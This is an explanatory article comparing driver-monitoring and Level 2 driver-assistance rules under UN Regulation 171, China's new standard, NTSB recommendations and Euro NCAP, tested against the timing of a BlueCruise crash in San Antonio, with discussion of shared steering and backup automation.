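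UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Under the original text, published on EUR-Lex, the car must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. A driver who keeps looking away must get a request to look at the road within 5 seconds, a stronger alert within 3 more seconds, and an instruction to take over within another 5. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger alert. The stop can therefore begin up to 18 seconds after the driver looks away, during which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 650 metres.

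Ford's 5-second limit, which the NTSB criticises, would meet the UN limit for a single look away from the road. Its 0.2-second look back at the road also matches the UN minimum, although the regulation requires that look to be "sufficient" for the situation. Ford's timer would probably not meet the UN requirement that carmakers address repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back.

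Changes under discussion in 2026 would tighten some of these provisions and loosen others. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a May proposal that would count a look at the dashboard as driving-related for up to 3 seconds and keep the 0.2-second minimum. It would also let systems omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways. A separate package would let the car initiate more actions itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway supported the package's driver-monitoring improvements but warned that the extensions could bring supervised systems too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the resulting technology risky.

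### China and the United States

China's compulsory national standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. Science and Technology Daily's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) reports that the standard sets different safety requirements for three types of system, starting with those that stay in a single lane.

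Driver monitoring is central to China's draft standard. Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* describes systems that continuously check whether the driver's hands are off the wheel and whether their eyes are off the road, with alerts that escalate at set times. Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* reports that under an earlier draft, the system would become unavailable for at least 30 minutes if a driver ignored the alerts. In this respect, the earlier draft went further than the UN regulation.

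The United States has no comparable requirement. NHTSA's 2013 glance guidelines are voluntary and cover built-in devices, not driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop monitoring standards together. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had the expertise to proceed alone. NHTSA presented the first results of its research that November but had not proposed a rule by March 2026, when the NTSB reported on the two Ford crashes.

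The NTSB then issued recommendations, none of which is binding. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. The monitoring system should warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and time its alerts to keep looks away as short as possible. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles and to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. It also asked the US Department of Transportation to publish guidelines for designing Level 2 systems that keep drivers engaged.

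### The San Antonio record under each rule

The San Antonio crash allows a rough test of these rules. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver never looked at the centre screen for longer than 1.6 seconds at a time, so neither Ford's timer nor a 3-second limit on single looks would have triggered an alert.

The longer look before that triggered the alert 8 seconds before impact. Ford's chime sounds after 5 or 8 seconds, depending on where the driver is looking, so the look must have begun 13 or 16 seconds before impact. The table shows when each rule would have produced its first alert for that look.

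| Rule | Look began 13 s before impact | Look began 16 s before impact | Alert in the last five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 5 s | 8 s before | 11 s before (message only) | No |
| UN Regulation 171, 5 s | 8 s before | 11 s before | Depends on the carmaker's method |
| Euro NCAP, one look of 3 s | 10 s before | 13 s before | No |
| Euro NCAP, extended to 4.5 s | 8.5 s before | 11.5 s before | No |
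| EU rule, 3.5 s | 9.5 s before | 12.5 s before | No |
| AttenD, 2 s buffer | 11 s before | 14 s before | 2.3 s before |

The figures for AttenD assume that the buffer was full at the start of the long look and again five seconds before impact. On that assumption, the last alert comes too late. But the buffer may not have been full five seconds before impact. If the driver had looked at the road for only one second just before the recording began, the buffer would have run out 4.1 seconds before impact, with 137 metres left. That is just over the 131 metres needed to stop if the driver responded to the alert at once.

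Euro NCAP's limit on total time looking away is harder to apply because the recording covers only the last five seconds before impact. The alerts at 29 and 8 seconds before impact each followed a look away of at least 5 seconds, so the total had reached the 10-second limit by 8 seconds before impact. If each look had lasted 8 seconds when its alert sounded, the total would have reached the limit 14 seconds before impact.

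A long enough look at the road between the two alerts would have restarted the count. In that case, the second long look away from the road and the final glances total 9 seconds, just short of the limit. If the second look lasted 8 seconds, the count passes the limit 2.6 seconds before impact. If the count restarted again after the second alert, it reaches only 4 seconds. The driver may also have glanced away at times the NTSB could not account for, so he probably exceeded the limit before the crash, but the released data do not show when.

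Ford's system alerted the driver eight seconds before impact, when the car was 267 metres from the Honda. That was early enough, since the distance was about twice what the car needed to stop. The driver probably looked up, since the recording shows no further alert, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. A shorter timer might have helped by alerting him earlier, but a rule requiring a longer look at the road would have addressed his return to the screen more directly.

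### How much an alert can prevent

Even a perfectly reliable timer lets the driver look away until the time limit, and the driver then needs time to respond. Suppose the driver in the earlier example, who is travelling at 120 km/h and looks away 250 metres from a stopped vehicle, takes one second to look up after the alert.

| Alert after | Eyes back on the road after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | Stops 18 m short |
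| 3 s | 4 s | Hits the vehicle at 52 km/h |
| 4.5 s | 5.5 s | Hits the vehicle at about 108 km/h |
| 5 s | 6 s | Hits the vehicle at 120 km/h, before braking starts |

The example deliberately uses an unfavourable starting distance. If the vehicle is 400 metres away, the driver stops in time in all four cases. Still, the example shows that the difference between a 3-second and a 5-second limit can be large for a driver whose timing is bad.

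### What drivers do after an alert

Alerts prompt an immediate response. At least about five minutes before the San Antonio crash, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel as it left hands-free mode. Both times, it detected his hands within two seconds, according to the NTSB. On Volvo's test track, reminders also seemed to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

It is less clear whether alerts make drivers supervise better between alerts. In an IIHS study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), which the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-required system got a first warning about their hands every 3.2 miles (5.1 km) on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. As drivers got used to the system over several weeks, fewer warnings escalated, but drivers looked away and did other things more often just before and after a warning. They seem to have learned how to keep warnings from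 escalating more than how to supervise the system.

The commuter study by Cooper's team points in a similar direction, since warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Drivers were triggering more warnings, which does not by itself mean that the alerts failed. But if the alerts had taught drivers to watch the road, the number of warnings should have fallen. Some drivers may have relied on the first alert as their signal to look up.

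Vibrating the seat made no visible difference in the small AttenD trial. More than a quarter of the Volvo drivers who received reminders still hit the obstacle, and nearly all of those who hit it were looking ahead. Alerts can return a driver's gaze to the road without correcting the belief that the car will brake.

None of these studies measured whether alerts reduce crashes on public roads. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar drivers in cars with different alert rules. Software updates that change these rules could make that comparison possible if carmakers released the data.

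Locking drivers out of the automation gives them a stronger reason to change their behavior. Euro NCAP gives extra points to cars that disable Level 2 automation for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. Under the original UN Regulation 171, a lock-out is compulsory only after the car has begun more than one emergency stop because the driver did not respond. A driver who looks up at every alert and then returns to a phone would never trigger the compulsory lock-out.

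Lock-outs also have a drawback. A frustrated driver may keep using the phone while steering by hand, when drifting out of the lane is again a danger. These studies did not test whether the threat of losing the automation prevents more distraction than the lock-out shifts into manual driving.

### Steering shared between driver and car

Monitoring is meant to restore the driver's attention after it lapses, while shared steering is meant to prevent the lapse by giving the driver something to do. In many systems, the driver has to overpower the lane centering to change the car's position in the lane, which may switch it off. A shared steering system yields to light pressure on the wheel, blends the driver's input with its own, and keeps assisting afterwards.

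Euro NCAP measures this by swerving slightly within the lane at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole, with lane centering on and off. The system gets full marks for steering effort if turning the wheel takes at most 2.5 newton-metres of torque, or at most a third more than with the system off. It gets none if the effort more than doubles and exceeds 2.5 newton-metres. Most of the remaining points are for continuing to steer through the swerve and for resuming automatically after the driver has moved partly into the next lane.

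To earn any driver-monitoring points in its main safety rating, a car that offers Level 2 automation must first earn at least half of the points for shared control and at least half of those for driver monitoring in its Level 2 grade.

The argument for shared steering is that drivers otherwise lose steering feedback. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that systems with shared control hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. A driver who can feel and see that the steering is imperfect has a reason to look up. The NTSB also cites research by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with a carmaker's later system, which steered continuously for longer, than with its earlier one.

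However, the loss of precision could make some glances more dangerous. In the earlier lane-departure example, a car drifting from the middle of a straight lane reached the line in 3.4 seconds. If shared steering lets the car wander 0.3 metres towards the line first, the time falls to 2.2 seconds. Shared steering improves safety in this situation only if it shortens drivers' glances enough to make up for the lost 1.2 seconds.

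A Level 2 system also has to involve the driver in more than holding the wheel. On the Volvo test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed, but those drivers had nothing to correct because the car steered almost perfectly. BlueCruise in the Mach-E stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections, but neither driver in the fatal BlueCruise crashes was making any just before impact. The San Antonio driver's hands were off the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

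Hands-free driving almost entirely rules out shared steering. Regulators are considering allowing hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, so shared steering may become less common on motorways, where a car travels farthest while the driver looks away.

### Automation as a backup for the driver

A more radical alternative is to have the driver steer as usual and the automation step in only when a camera detects that the driver has looked away. The driver still gets the feedback that makes manual drivers look up, and a computer, which isn't subject to boredom, does the supervising.

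Cabrall and colleagues have studied such systems in driving simulators, including in an experiment with 91 people. The *Adaptive automation* experiment showed that drivers who look back and forth quickly can escape detection, so backup systems need a rule for short looks, as alert systems do.

The delay before the automation takes over matters less for steering than for braking. If a car drifts sideways at 0.26 metres per second and the backup needs one second to recognise that the driver has looked away, the car drifts only 0.26 metres in that time. To brake for a stopped vehicle, the backup must first detect it, and many current systems fail to do so at motorway speed. When the backup does detect something, it could still help by braking earlier, on the assumption that a distracted driver will not brake.

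Production cars are starting to use a limited form of this idea. To earn full marks from Euro NCAP, a car's collision warning or AEB must react at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away, and must do so within one second of the driver looking away. Lane support must also keep a distracted driver in the lane, but may refrain from intervening when the driver is attentive.

A fifth of a second can matter when braking starts late. A car travelling at 80 km/h that starts braking at 0.7 g when a stopped vehicle is 30 metres away would hit it at about 33 km/h. Braking 0.2 seconds earlier would add 4.4 metres of braking distance and halve the impact speed to about 16 km/h.

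Backup automation is appealing for regulators because it can work even if drivers don't trust or notice it. But drivers who notice that the car steers whenever they look away may look away for longer, in effect using the system as Level 2 automation that they turn on by picking up a phone. Making the help unobtrusive, or slowing the car while it is active, might reduce that temptation. A fair trial would have to last for weeks, because drivers may take that long to discover what the system lets them do.
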